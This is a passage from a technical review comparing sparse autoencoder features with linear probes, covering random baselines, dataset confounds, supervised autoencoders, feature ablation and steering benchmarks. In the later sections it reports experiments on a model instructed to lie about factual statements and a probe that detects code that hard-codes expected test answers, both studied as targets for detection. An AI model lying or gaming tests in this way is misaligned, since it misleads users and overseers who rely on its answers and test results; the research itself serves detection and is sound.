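The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests. A unit-length direction that has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can have a component of length 0.6 at right angles to it, so it could reach a cosine of 0.6 with a concept's direction. The best of 73,728 random directions in this space would typically reach about 0.1. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the 0.8 limit almost certainly stops any feature from matching a given direction exactly, but a feature can be useful without an exact match.

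This freedom isn't the whole explanation. When they tightened the limit to a cosine of 0.95, which leaves a component of at most 0.31, one-feature probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68. They suggest that the encoder learns to pick useful combinations from a large random dictionary, but don't claim to have confirmed this.

They also tested autoencoders on artificial data with 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. When some directions were active much more often than others, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions, and the other three types recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all among the most frequent. The most frequent 8% of directions account for about 55% of all activity in these data, so an autoencoder can reconstruct much of the data while missing nearly every rare direction. But when all directions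 were equally common, BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions and still explained about two thirds of the variance, whereas TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions.

TopK's advantage didn't carry over to the language model, where its restricted versions were again competitive with the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves. They recommend training the three baselines alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each measure separately. A researcher who claims that a feature represents a concept would then also report how well the best feature from a frozen encoder matches the same labels.

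### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Another check randomises the network being studied instead of the autoencoder. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. In another, they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each input token. They also used the models' weights from before training.

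The researchers generated descriptions of 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model was then given passages with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether the marked tokens were those that activated the feature. In the largest model, the AUC of these judgments was similar for the trained and random networks. In smaller models, the random networks scored lower relative to the trained ones.

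As a control, Heap and colleagues kept the trained network but replaced each token's embedding with fresh random numbers every time the token appeared. The AUC then fell almost to chance. Ordinary random networks may therefore score highly because a word such as "river" still starts from the same vector each time, so an autoencoder can learn a feature for it that a language model can easily describe.

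To test how specific the features were, Heap and colleagues measured how a feature's activation is distributed over different tokens. If a share $q_t$ of the total falls on token $t$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t q_t \log_2 q_t .$$

The entropy of a feature's activation across tokens is 0 bits if it responds to a single token and 3 bits if it responds equally to eight. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers. In random networks, it was generally lower and didn't rise in the same way, so features in later layers still responded to only one token or a few. A feature can therefore get a good description score just by responding to particular words, and it can match a label in the same way if those words predict the label. The control tasks showed that probes can exploit word identity too.

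Heap and colleagues also give a milder interpretation of their results. A random network performs a simple computation, since it passes on the sparse structure of its input, and the autoencoder may describe that computation correctly. On this view, the features are accurate but contain no information about what the network learned in training.

Other results suggest that the problem depends on the task and the measure. Bricken and colleagues had found that description scores clearly separated trained one-layer networks from random ones. An earlier study of chess-playing networks also found that autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that language may be unusual because many words and concepts are rare, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

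Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia-1B with the measures in SAEBench. Autoencoders trained on the real model generally scored significantly higher than those trained on a random one. The exception was a test of whether removing the features for one class harms only the probe for that class. They warn against reading much into this result, because probes on the random network start from a much lower accuracy, which leaves less for the removal to change.

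The two studies are compatible. Heap and colleagues mainly tested whether a language model could describe the features accurately and whether the autoencoder could reconstruct the activations, while several of SAEBench's measures test whether features correspond to labelled concepts. The probes' lower accuracy also shows that labels can distinguish a trained network from a random one if the concept requires more than recognising individual words.

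### Confounds that features and probes share

Random baselines and held-out examples cannot reveal a confound that runs through a whole dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues found one in a task that involves classifying texts as written by a person or by ChatGPT. A single feature had an AUC of 0.82, but it seems to respond mainly to full stops and other punctuation. ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop, and human texts more often ended in a space. The classifiers read only the last token, so this difference was enough to separate many of the texts.

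The AUC of an on-or-off detector is 0.5 plus half the difference between the share of positive examples that activate it and the share of negative examples that do. For example, if 80% of ChatGPT's texts and 16% of people's texts ended in a full stop, a feature that detects final full stops would distinguish the two groups with an AUC of 0.82.

Logistic regression on the raw activations relied on the same clue. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran that classifier on 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, it was most active on punctuation. The feature, the probe and the labels agreed, but their agreement didn't show that the model recognises ChatGPT's writing. Comparing the feature's direction with the probe's wouldn't have helped, since both could represent punctuation. The feature's advantage was that its activity was easy to inspect, which is how the researchers noticed the problem.

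Another of their tasks is to tell whether a newspaper published a headline while Barack Obama was president. The best feature, described as "strings of numbers, often with mathematical notations", had an AUC of 0.782. This is unlikely to be luck, because the best of 128 useless features would typically score about 0.65 even with only 100 test examples, the smallest number in the study.

Kantamneni and colleagues consider this feature spurious. They didn't establish the cause, but it may be that headlines from different years came from sources with different formatting. The description could also be wrong, as it was for the Italy feature. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to read the headlines that activate the feature, then add or remove numbers and see whether its activity changes.

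### Sentences with correlated concepts

Researchers usually discover confounds after the fact, but Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) created them deliberately in *From Isolation to Entanglement* to test how strongly two concepts must be correlated before features and probes fail to distinguish them. They generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each labelled for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They then repeated training sentences that combined two chosen values, such as positive sentiment and science, until those values had the desired correlation.

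The more strongly two concepts are correlated, the better a detector for one appears to detect the other. If two yes-or-no concepts are each present in half of the sentences and have a correlation of $\rho$, their labels agree on a share $(1+\rho)/2$ of the sentences. At a correlation of 0.5, a perfect detector for science classifies 75% of sentences correctly for positive sentiment. At 0.9, it classifies 95% correctly, so only 5% of the training sentences would reveal that it detects the wrong concept. If the concepts occur independently in the test data, the same detector is right about sentiment only half the time.

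An autoencoder doesn't see the labels, but sparsity favours merging concepts that nearly always appear together, as in the "blue square" example.

Mueller and colleagues compared several types of autoencoder with logistic regression probes on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. For each concept value, they found the feature whose activation had the highest correlation with the labels, then averaged these correlations. For probes, they correlated the probe's score with the labels. They included an untrained autoencoder to show how high the average could get by chance.

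They also wanted to know whether features mix concepts and whether concepts are spread over many features. They trained classifiers on all the features and measured how much each feature contributed to predicting each concept. If $r_{ij}$ is feature $i$'s share of the total importance for concept $j$, the completeness of that concept is

$$C_j = 1 + \sum_i r_{ij}\log r_{ij} .$$

Completeness is 1 if only one feature contributes to predicting a concept. The logarithm in its formula uses the number of features as its base, so completeness is 0 if every feature contributes equally. For example, if ten of 1,000 features share the importance equally, completeness is about 0.67. A similar score, disentanglement, is high when each feature is important for only one concept.

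Probes identified the concepts better than the autoencoders at correlations up to 0.9, usually by a large margin. The probes' scores held steady up to a correlation of 0.5 and then began to fall. Among the autoencoders, the type that Joshi and colleagues developed did best or nearly best, and its scores didn't fall even when the two values always occurred together. Unlike an ordinary autoencoder, it learns from the differences between paired texts, so it has information about what changes between them.

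Disentanglement was high for all the autoencoders, but completeness was low. Most features were informative about one concept, but adding features for a given concept typically kept helping until there were about ten. In these data, splitting a concept across features was therefore a more common problem than mixing concepts in one feature.

Even so, a feature that scored well on these measures could still affect other concepts. When Mueller and colleagues increased the activation of the best feature for one concept, probes on the model's last layer often detected changes in others. They divided the intended change by the sum of the unintended ones, so a score below 1 means the unintended changes were larger in total. In Gemma-2-2B, TopK features averaged 0.45 when the training correlation was 0.1 and 0.67 when it was 0.9. The side effects here were smaller relative to the intended change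 at the higher correlation, so they can't be due only to correlations in the autoencoder's training data.

The experiment used only four concepts, and its sentences are much simpler and more uniform than ordinary text, so we shouldn't treat a correlation of 0.5 as a general safety limit. The experiment does support testing a feature and a probe on examples where the suspected confound varies independently of the concept. Adding examples in which the confound and the concept still occur together won't separate them.

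### Counting evidence from the same dataset

Agreement between several comparisons should make us more confident only to the extent that they could have failed separately. Bayes' rule makes this precise. It multiplies the prior odds that a feature represents a concept by the strength of each independent finding:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times L_1 \times L_2 \times L_3 .$$

Here $L_1$ is how many times more likely the first finding is if the feature represents the concept than if it doesn't, and likewise for the others.

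Suppose we start with a probability of 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, and then make three findings that each favour the concept by 4 to 1. If the findings are independent, together they favour it by 64 to 1, which raises the odds to 16 to 1 and the probability to 94%.

Now suppose all three findings rest on one dataset. If the feature represents the concept, all three tests succeed. If it doesn't, they succeed only if the dataset contains a confound, which has a probability of 25%. Each finding on its own still favours the concept by 4 to 1. But once one test succeeds, the other two are certain to succeed whether or not the feature represents the concept, so they add no evidence. The odds rise only to 1 to 1, a probability of 50%.

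| Datasets behind the three findings | Combined strength | Final probability |
|---|---|---|
| Three unrelated datasets | 64 | 94% |
| Two unrelated datasets | 16 | 80% |
| One dataset | 4 | 50% |

Repeated tests on one dataset are rarely completely redundant. For example, a second test may rule out a chance match even if it shares a confound with the first. The correct figure is then somewhat above 50% but may be far below 94%.

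Comparing a feature with the labels, a probe with the labels, and the feature with the probe gives overlapping evidence. If the feature and the probe each predict the labels correctly on 90% of the same set of examples, they must agree with each other on at least 80% of that set, so most of their agreement follows from the first two results. Comparing their directions adds more evidence, because the autoencoder learned its decoder directions without labels. But a confound such as punctuation can still produce a match, because it has features of its own.

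Repeating the comparison with another dictionary or another kind of probe makes the result less dependent on a particular training run, but the result still depends on the labels. To make it independent of them, researchers need examples from a different source, preferably with different annotators and a different format. If a language model wrote the examples, labelled them and described the feature, its errors can affect all three.

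### Autoencoders trained on labels

Some recent autoencoders use the labels during training, which makes agreement with those labels even less informative. *AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reserves one unit, called a slot, for each concept in a fixed list. It first trains the autoencoder in the usual way, then continues training with extra loss terms that tie the slots to the labels. In the main experiment, GPT-2 answers questions about fictional people, and the six concepts are the kinds of fact asked about, such as birth city or employer.

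If $z_j$ is the activation of slot $j$ and $c$ is the labelled concept, the term that assigns concepts to slots is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = -\log \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

This is the usual loss for logistic regression with more than two classes. Each slot's activation is a linear function of GPT-2's activation, with negative values set to zero, so a slot is nearly a linear probe inside an autoencoder. If a slot agrees with an ordinary probe trained on the same labels, we learn little more than that two similar classifiers gave similar answers.

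At layer 6, the correct slot was the most active one for 100% of test questions, averaged over the six concepts. When Yang and colleagues removed the alignment term, this share fell to 16.7%, the rate expected from guessing among six slots. It also fell almost to chance when they removed another supervised term, which trains the slots to predict the answers. They acknowledge that the one-to-one match is a product of the supervision and doesn't necessarily reflect how the model organises the concepts. An ordinary autoencoder on the same model spread each concept over hundreds or thousands of features.

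Supervision can't create information that the activations lack. At layer 0, where the activations carry little context, the same training gave a share of only 0.238. At layer 6, the slots were right 91% of the time on questions whose wording didn't appear in training. Like a successful probe, these results are evidence that a simple rule can read the concepts at layer 6, but not that GPT-2 has a separate unit for each concept.

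*Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach to images, but its labels come from other models. A vision-language model labels whether a concept such as a beard is present, and a segmentation model marks where it is. The concept units then learn to reproduce both labels. If the vision-language model often labels shadows as beards, the units can learn the same mistake, and testing them against more of that model's labels won't reveal it.

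Ding and colleagues also report that units trained on facial concepts help reconstruct faces more accurately than backgrounds. The background error was 1.40 to 1.47 times the face error, compared with about 1.0 for a method trained only on whether each concept is present. This shows that the position labels had the intended effect, but not that the network separates faces from backgrounds in the same way.

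*Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which the labels determine which units can be active. Each concept has its own block of ten numbers, which is zero for any prompt without the concept and takes the same learned values for every prompt with it. The main version has no encoder, so the activations don't affect when a block is active. The block for "blond hair" would therefore match its labels perfectly even if someone had shuffled those labels before training.

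The match with labels is therefore not evidence here, but other results can be. El Harzli and colleagues trained their autoencoder on about 1,500 prompts for an image generator, leaving out some combinations of concepts. They then replaced the block for brown hair with the one for blond hair, in settings where the training prompts had no blond characters with blue eyes. The hair colour changed correctly in all the images they inspected, more than 50, although other details sometimes changed too. With shuffled labels, the blocks would have had no consistent connection to hair colour, so this test could have failed.

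## Using interventions to decide between features and probes

Swapping the block for brown hair with the one for blond hair is an intervention, because it changes something inside the model to see whether the output changes. Most of the comparisons so far don't intervene. Features, probes and labels can all show that a concept is present in an activation, but not that the model uses it.

Suppose a model classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and its activation at some layer is $(s, t)$, where $s$ is the sentiment and $t$ is 1 if the review is in the past tense. If the next layer uses only $s$, tense has no effect on the answer. A probe along (0, 1) would still detect tense perfectly, an autoencoder could learn a feature for it, and both would agree with human labels.

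Ablation tests for use by removing something from the activation. To remove a direction $w$ of length one, or the contribution of a set $S$ of features, researchers replace $x$ with

$$x - (w \cdot x)\,w \qquad \text{or} \qquad x - \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x)\, d_i ,$$

and let the model continue from there. In the example, removing (0, 1) would leave every answer unchanged. Steering, the opposite test, replaces $x$ with $x + \alpha d$.

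### Removing a property from a model

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) used this idea to test whether a model uses the properties that probes detect. Earlier work had found that models encode linguistic properties that their task doesn't require. The paper erased a property, such as part of speech, from the representations of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. It then passed the altered representations to the layer that predicts the words and measured how much the predictions changed. It found that a property could be easy to probe without being important for BERT's predictions.

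Tiwari and colleagues cite later work requiring that such tests remove the concept completely and leave unrelated information intact. If the activation in the example were $(s, t, t)$ and the next layer read the last number, removing only the middle one would change nothing, and we would wrongly conclude that the model ignores tense. Damaging unrelated information causes the opposite error, where we wrongly conclude that the model uses tense. If another concept's direction has a cosine of 0.9 with the removed one, only 44% of the other direction's length remains, so the output may change because the other concept was damaged.

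### Ablating the features behind a truth probe

Tiwari and colleagues ablated features and a probe together. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, such as ones about which country a city is in, and instructed it to give the wrong True or False answer. Their probe is a direction at layer 20 that separates true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98. They found it by predicting the activations from the labels, so it is closer to a difference in means than to logistic regression.

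They rejected logistic regression because the strength of regularization determined which features looked important. Training accuracy stayed between 0.98 and 1.00 at every strength. But of the unregularized probe's top 30 features, 23 remained in the top 30 under light regularization and only 4 under the strongest. There may therefore be no single answer to which features a probe relies on, even for one dataset and one kind of probe.

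The test has four steps:

1. Rank the 16,384 features by alignment with the probe, $|w \cdot d_i|$.
2. Rank them again by how sensitive the model's answer is to each feature. If $M$ is the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False", the sensitivity is the average size of $\partial M / \partial f_i$.
3. Form a shared group of features that are near the top of both rankings, a probe-only group that is near the top of the first ranking only, and a random group, all of the same size.
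4. Remove each group's contribution from the activation and count how many answers flip between True and False.

The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features. This is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but most of the features best aligned with the probe were not among those the answer was most sensitive to.

Removing 16 shared features flipped 13% of the model's answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing probe-only features flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The model still answered True or False every time, so the ablation hadn't simply broken it. The gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Removing shared features then flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for probe-only features.

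The random group is a weak control because most features in a sparse dictionary are inactive on any given prompt, and removing an inactive feature has no effect. Random features that were about as active as the shared ones would have been a fairer comparison.

### Why the best-aligned features had little effect

Removing feature $i$ changes the probe's score and the model's margin by

$$\Delta(w \cdot x) = -f_i\,(w \cdot d_i), \qquad \Delta M \approx -f_i\, \frac{\partial M}{\partial f_i} .$$

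Both changes depend on the feature's activation $f_i$, which neither ranking includes. For example, a feature with an alignment of 0.5 and an activation of 0.1 contributes 0.05 to the probe's score, while one with an alignment of 0.1 and an activation of 8 contributes 0.8.

Tiwari and colleagues therefore tried a selection method that accounts for activation. It learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each feature so that a few features can reproduce the probe's scores, then keeps the 16 features with the largest weights. Only 3 of these were among the 16 features best aligned with the probe. The table compares removing groups of 16 features with removing the whole probe direction.

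| What was removed | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole probe direction | 18.1% | Not reported |
| Features that reproduce the probe's scores | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared features | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Features best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Features to which the answer is most sensitive | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Despite its title, *Decodability is Not Causality* describes a case where the probe's direction does affect the model's answers. The features that reproduced the probe's scores had almost as large an effect, although the method that selected them used no information about those answers. Choosing features by their decoder directions alone failed, which is a further reason not to rely on cosine similarity when matching features to probes.

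The shared features flipped twice as many answers as the best-aligned features but changed the probe's score much less, so they may affect the answer mainly through the parts of their directions that are orthogonal to the probe direction. Tiwari and colleagues say that the shared features recover two thirds of the probe direction's effect, but two interventions can flip similar numbers of answers for different reasons. A better test would remove only the part of each feature that lies along the probe direction, as Chanin and colleagues did with the "short" feature.

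The experiment also provides less evidence about deception than its setting suggests. In one run with 800 statements, the model answered True 710 times before ablation. Ablation changed 86 of those answers to False (12%) and only 4 of the False answers to True (4%). Tiwari and colleagues see this as a consistent push towards False, but the raw counts exaggerate the difference because the model had mostly answered True. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the ablation didn't make the model more honest.

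The effect varied with the topic and the number of features. Removing 16 shared features flipped 24% of answers about translations from Spanish but none about which class an animal belongs to. In another run, the share of flipped answers reached 31% with 96 shared features and fell to 10% with 126, because the lowest-ranked features pushed the answer the other way. The main results come from one probe, one layer and one autoencoder, so they may not hold elsewhere.

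### When the features don't contain the probe's signal

Tiwari and colleagues tried the same approach on a second probe, for the language model Qwen3-8B. It separates correct programs from ones that pass the visible tests by hard-coding the expected answers. Any probe's score on an activation (ignoring its offset) splits into two parts:

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \hat{x} + w \cdot (x - \hat{x}) .$$

The first part comes from the autoencoder's reconstruction and the second from the reconstruction error, which is what the reconstruction misses. For this probe, the average score differed between the two kinds of program by 3.84 on the raw activations but by 1.00 on the reconstructions. The remaining 2.84, or 74%, was in the reconstruction error.

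Removing the 50 features that best reproduced the probe's scores flipped 32.7% of its predictions on the reconstructions but only 2.1% on the raw activations. We would expect this, since even removing the first part completely would leave most of the gap in place. If the researchers had tested only the reconstructions, they might have concluded that these features explained the probe.

This second test measured only the probe's predictions, not the model's behaviour. An ablation that left the model's programs unchanged wouldn't have shown that the model doesn't use the information, because most of the probe's signal would have remained. Researchers therefore need to compare the probe's scores on $x$ and $\hat{x}$ before interpreting a feature ablation.

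### A sentence task with a known solution

The truth experiment compares features with a single probe, while *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) compares whole dictionaries. It uses a task for which earlier research had worked out roughly how the model finds the answer. GPT-2 Small reads sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". According to the earlier research, the model detects which name is repeated and where it occurs, then copies the other name.

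This gives three attributes to label: the name that should come next, the repeated name, and which of the two appears first. Makelov and colleagues built a supervised dictionary with one vector for each value of each attribute. The vector for "Mary" as the next name, for example, is

$$u_{\text{next}=\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[x \mid \text{next} = \text{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[x] ,$$

which is the average activation for those sentences minus the overall average. They approximate each activation as the overall average plus its three attribute vectors. They then compared this dictionary with autoencoders in three ways.

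**Approximation.** They replaced the activations with their reconstructions and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name survived. They also did the reverse, keeping only the average activation and the reconstruction error. If the reconstruction contains everything needed for the task, the model should succeed in the first case and fail in the second. Standard autoencoders trained on sentences of this type did well, but those trained on ordinary web text did not.

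**Control.** To change the next name from Mary to Anna, the supervised dictionary subtracts one vector and adds another. The edit succeeds if the model then predicts the same word as when it receives the real activation for the sentence with Anna. With an autoencoder, Makelov and colleagues could remove one feature and add one. They also measured how much of the activation each edit replaced, because an edit can succeed even if the dictionary hasn't separated the attributes. If a dictionary had one feature for every combination of the three attributes, swapping a single feature would replace all the sentence's information and always succeed.

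Standard autoencoders were much worse than the supervised dictionary at these edits. TopK autoencoders and, to a lesser extent, gated autoencoders, another newer type, were competitive with it. They did best when the researchers chose the features that brought the activation closest to the desired one, regardless of what those features seemed to represent. Choosing features by their F1 score against the attribute values worked less well. An autoencoder with a frozen random decoder did much worse, so the learned directions contributed to the edits' success.

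Many features matched an attribute value, or a combination of values, with an F1 score above 0.8. Makelov and colleagues describe this interpretability analysis as exploratory.

The good results for control come from favourable conditions. The successful autoencoders were trained on sentences from the task, and the TopK ones had three active features per activation, to match the supervised dictionary. The best method of choosing features also needed the activation the edit was meant to produce. The study therefore shows that an autoencoder can learn directions about as useful as supervised ones, but it doesn't show that a general-purpose dictionary will contain such directions. The supervised dictionary also depended on knowing the right attributes, which researchers rarely know for less artificial tasks.

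### Steering scores in AxBench

AxBench tested control on a much wider range of concepts. For each of its 500 concepts per layer, Wu and colleagues added a direction to Gemma-2's activations while it responded to ordinary instructions. A language model then scored each response from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept ($C$), followed the instruction ($I$) and read fluently ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

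$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F} ,$$

and is zero if any of the three scores is zero. A response that is full of the concept but ignores the instruction therefore gets nothing. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best one on half of the instructions and reported the score on the other half.

| Method | Average steering score |
|---|---|
| Prompting the model to include the concept | 0.894 |
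| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained both to detect and to steer | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| Feature picked by its description | 0.165 |
| Feature picked by its labels | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 |

The linear probe was nearly the best detector on the same benchmark, but it steered worse than a feature picked by its description. Using labels to pick the feature greatly improved detection but slightly lowered the steering score.

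One possible reason for the probe's low score is that it also cancels interference. The logistic regression probe from the first section, where the concept's direction was (1, 0) and an unrelated property's was (0.6, 0.8), can be written as

$$(0.8, -0.6) = 1.25\,(1, 0) - 0.75\,(0.6, 0.8) ,$$

so adding it to an activation strengthens the concept but also suppresses the unrelated property. The difference in means adds only the concept. This fits the earlier findings of Marks and Tegmark and of Bajwa and Poesio, who also got larger effects from the difference in means.

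All the single directions except ReFT-r1 scored far below prompting, so comparing features with probes means comparing two weak methods of control. Wu and colleagues add that the automatic descriptions tend to name particular words and miss more abstract concepts.

### Whether AxBench used the wrong features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that researchers have been choosing features by the wrong criterion. Researchers usually describe a feature by the text that activates it, but this description may not match the feature's effect on the output. The paper therefore distinguishes input features, which respond to certain words, from output features, which make the model produce certain words.

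To tell them apart, they multiply a feature's decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into word scores. This gives a list of the 20 tokens that the feature should promote most. The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they strongly amplify the feature while the model reads a neutral phrase, "In my experience,". They then take the highest-ranked token on the list and compute

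$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p ,$$

where $r$ is the token's rank among all possible next tokens, $|V|$ is the number of those tokens and $p$ is its probability. The output score is the increase in $P$ caused by amplifying the feature.

One feature at layer 8 of Gemma-2 activates on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". A feature at layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it made the model write fluently about hair. Few features scored highly on both measures. High input scores were most common in early layers and high output scores in late ones.

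They then repeated AxBench's steering test on Gemma-2-9B and discarded features with low output scores. The table compares their results with some of AxBench's.

| Method | Source | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features, no filter | AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Features, no filter | Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Features with an output score of at least 0.1 | Arad and colleagues | 0.546 | 0.470 |
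| ReFT-r1 | AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a nearly threefold improvement over AxBench, but much of it was present before they filtered anything. Filtering raised their average score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31. They suggest that their unfiltered scores could be higher than AxBench's because of a different sample of instructions or instability in the language model's scores. In either case, the other methods, which they didn't rerun, might also have scored higher in their setup.

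The filter also discards a concept along with its feature instead of finding a better feature for it, so the filtered average covers only the concepts that remain. These may be easier for every method. To know whether features perform as well as the difference in means and ReFT-r1, we would need scores for those methods on the same concepts. The results do support the narrower claim that the text that activates a feature is a poor guide to what the feature will do when amplified.

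### Choosing features by human tags

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) reply differently in *Steering LLMs?*, connecting steering with human labels. They replaced the features' automatic descriptions with tags, such as "baseball", that people had attached to their own posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They counted a feature as present in a post if it was active on more than a chosen share of the tokens, then compared this with the post's tags.

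Their measure is a modified F1 that gives extra weight to false alarms:

$$\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + \kappa\, FP + FN}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)} .$$

Here $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of correct detections, false alarms and misses, $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag, and $\pi_0$ is a reference share fixed at 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, $\kappa$ is about 10, so a false alarm counts about ten times as much as a miss. This measure allows fair comparisons between rare and common tags. The low $\pi_0$ also favours features that are active mainly on posts clearly about the topic.

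Jørgensen and Hansen considered only tags with at least 50 posts, required a minimum output score, and kept the 50 best remaining feature-tag pairs. On several forums, these features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline. They still scored below prompting, although the paper's full title says that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. Prompting also did better with these tags than with the automatic descriptions, so part of the improvement probably came from simpler concepts. Like Arad and colleagues' filter, the selection leaves out concepts that no feature matches well.

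The more informative result was that the features steered only slightly worse without the output score, even though matching tags to activity doesn't involve the model's output. For these concepts, a strict match with human labels was therefore a fairly good sign that a feature would also produce the concept. However, the labels don't fully account for this result, because the researchers had tuned some of the selection settings to improve steering. The researchers also found that the scoring model sometimes gave a zero to a response that did contain the concept.

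### Whether better descriptions predict better steering

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked whether autoencoders with more interpretable features are also better for steering. They trained 90 autoencoders on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability with a description score and steering with a score that follows AxBench.

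They compared the two rankings using Kendall's coefficient. With no ties, this is the share of autoencoder pairs that both measures rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. It was 0.298, so the measures agreed on about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. The relationship was strongest for the sparsest autoencoders, at 0.54. It was slightly negative for the two densest groups, but those groups were too small to rule out a positive relationship.

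Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying them changes the model's certainty about the next token. They computed the change in $-\log p_{\max}$, where $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the most likely token. For example, a rise in $p_{\max}$ from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers this quantity from 0.69 to 0.22. Features that cause large changes in either direction are candidates for steering. This test doesn't require a description of the feature or a list of the tokens it promotes.

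| Features used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in certainty | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The scores in the paper's table are 41%, 37% and 13% higher than those for selection by output score, or about 30% on average. The paper reports the average improvement as 52.52%, which is the difference between the two methods' percentage gains over no selection. Some of the improvement may come from choosing the best of several groups of features for each autoencoder after testing how well they steered.

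After selection, Kendall's coefficient fell to 0.08, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.22. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability doesn't predict how well the best steering features work. But the interpretability score still covered the whole autoencoder, while the new steering score covered only the selected features, so the study doesn't show whether the selected features with better descriptions steered better.

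This makes the result easier to reconcile with Jørgensen and Hansen's. Jørgensen and Hansen chose individual features that closely matched a human tag, whereas Wang and colleagues compared average scores for whole autoencoders. A dictionary whose descriptions are mediocre on average can still contain a few features that both match a human concept and produce it.

### Adding words to the input

Researchers can also intervene on the input, as Klotz and colleagues did with edited photographs. This tests what a feature detects, not whether the model uses it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to features that seem to represent reasoning. Such features are typically chosen because they are more active on reasoning than on other text. But the two kinds of text also use different words, so a feature that responds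 only to "therefore" might be mistaken for a reasoning feature.

Ma and colleagues inserted a few of the words associated with each candidate feature into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated between 45% and 90% of the candidates. For the remaining features, a language model found, as counterexamples, text without reasoning that activated them and paraphrases of reasoning that kept the meaning but suppressed them.

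A probe trained on the same texts could share this confound. A feature's response to the inserted words doesn't prove that it detects only words, since a model might use "therefore" as evidence that reasoning is under way. But the paraphrases are harder to explain this way, because the feature stopped activating even though the reasoning was still there. Ma and colleagues also steered with some of the candidate features in a small test, and the model's benchmark results hardly changed.
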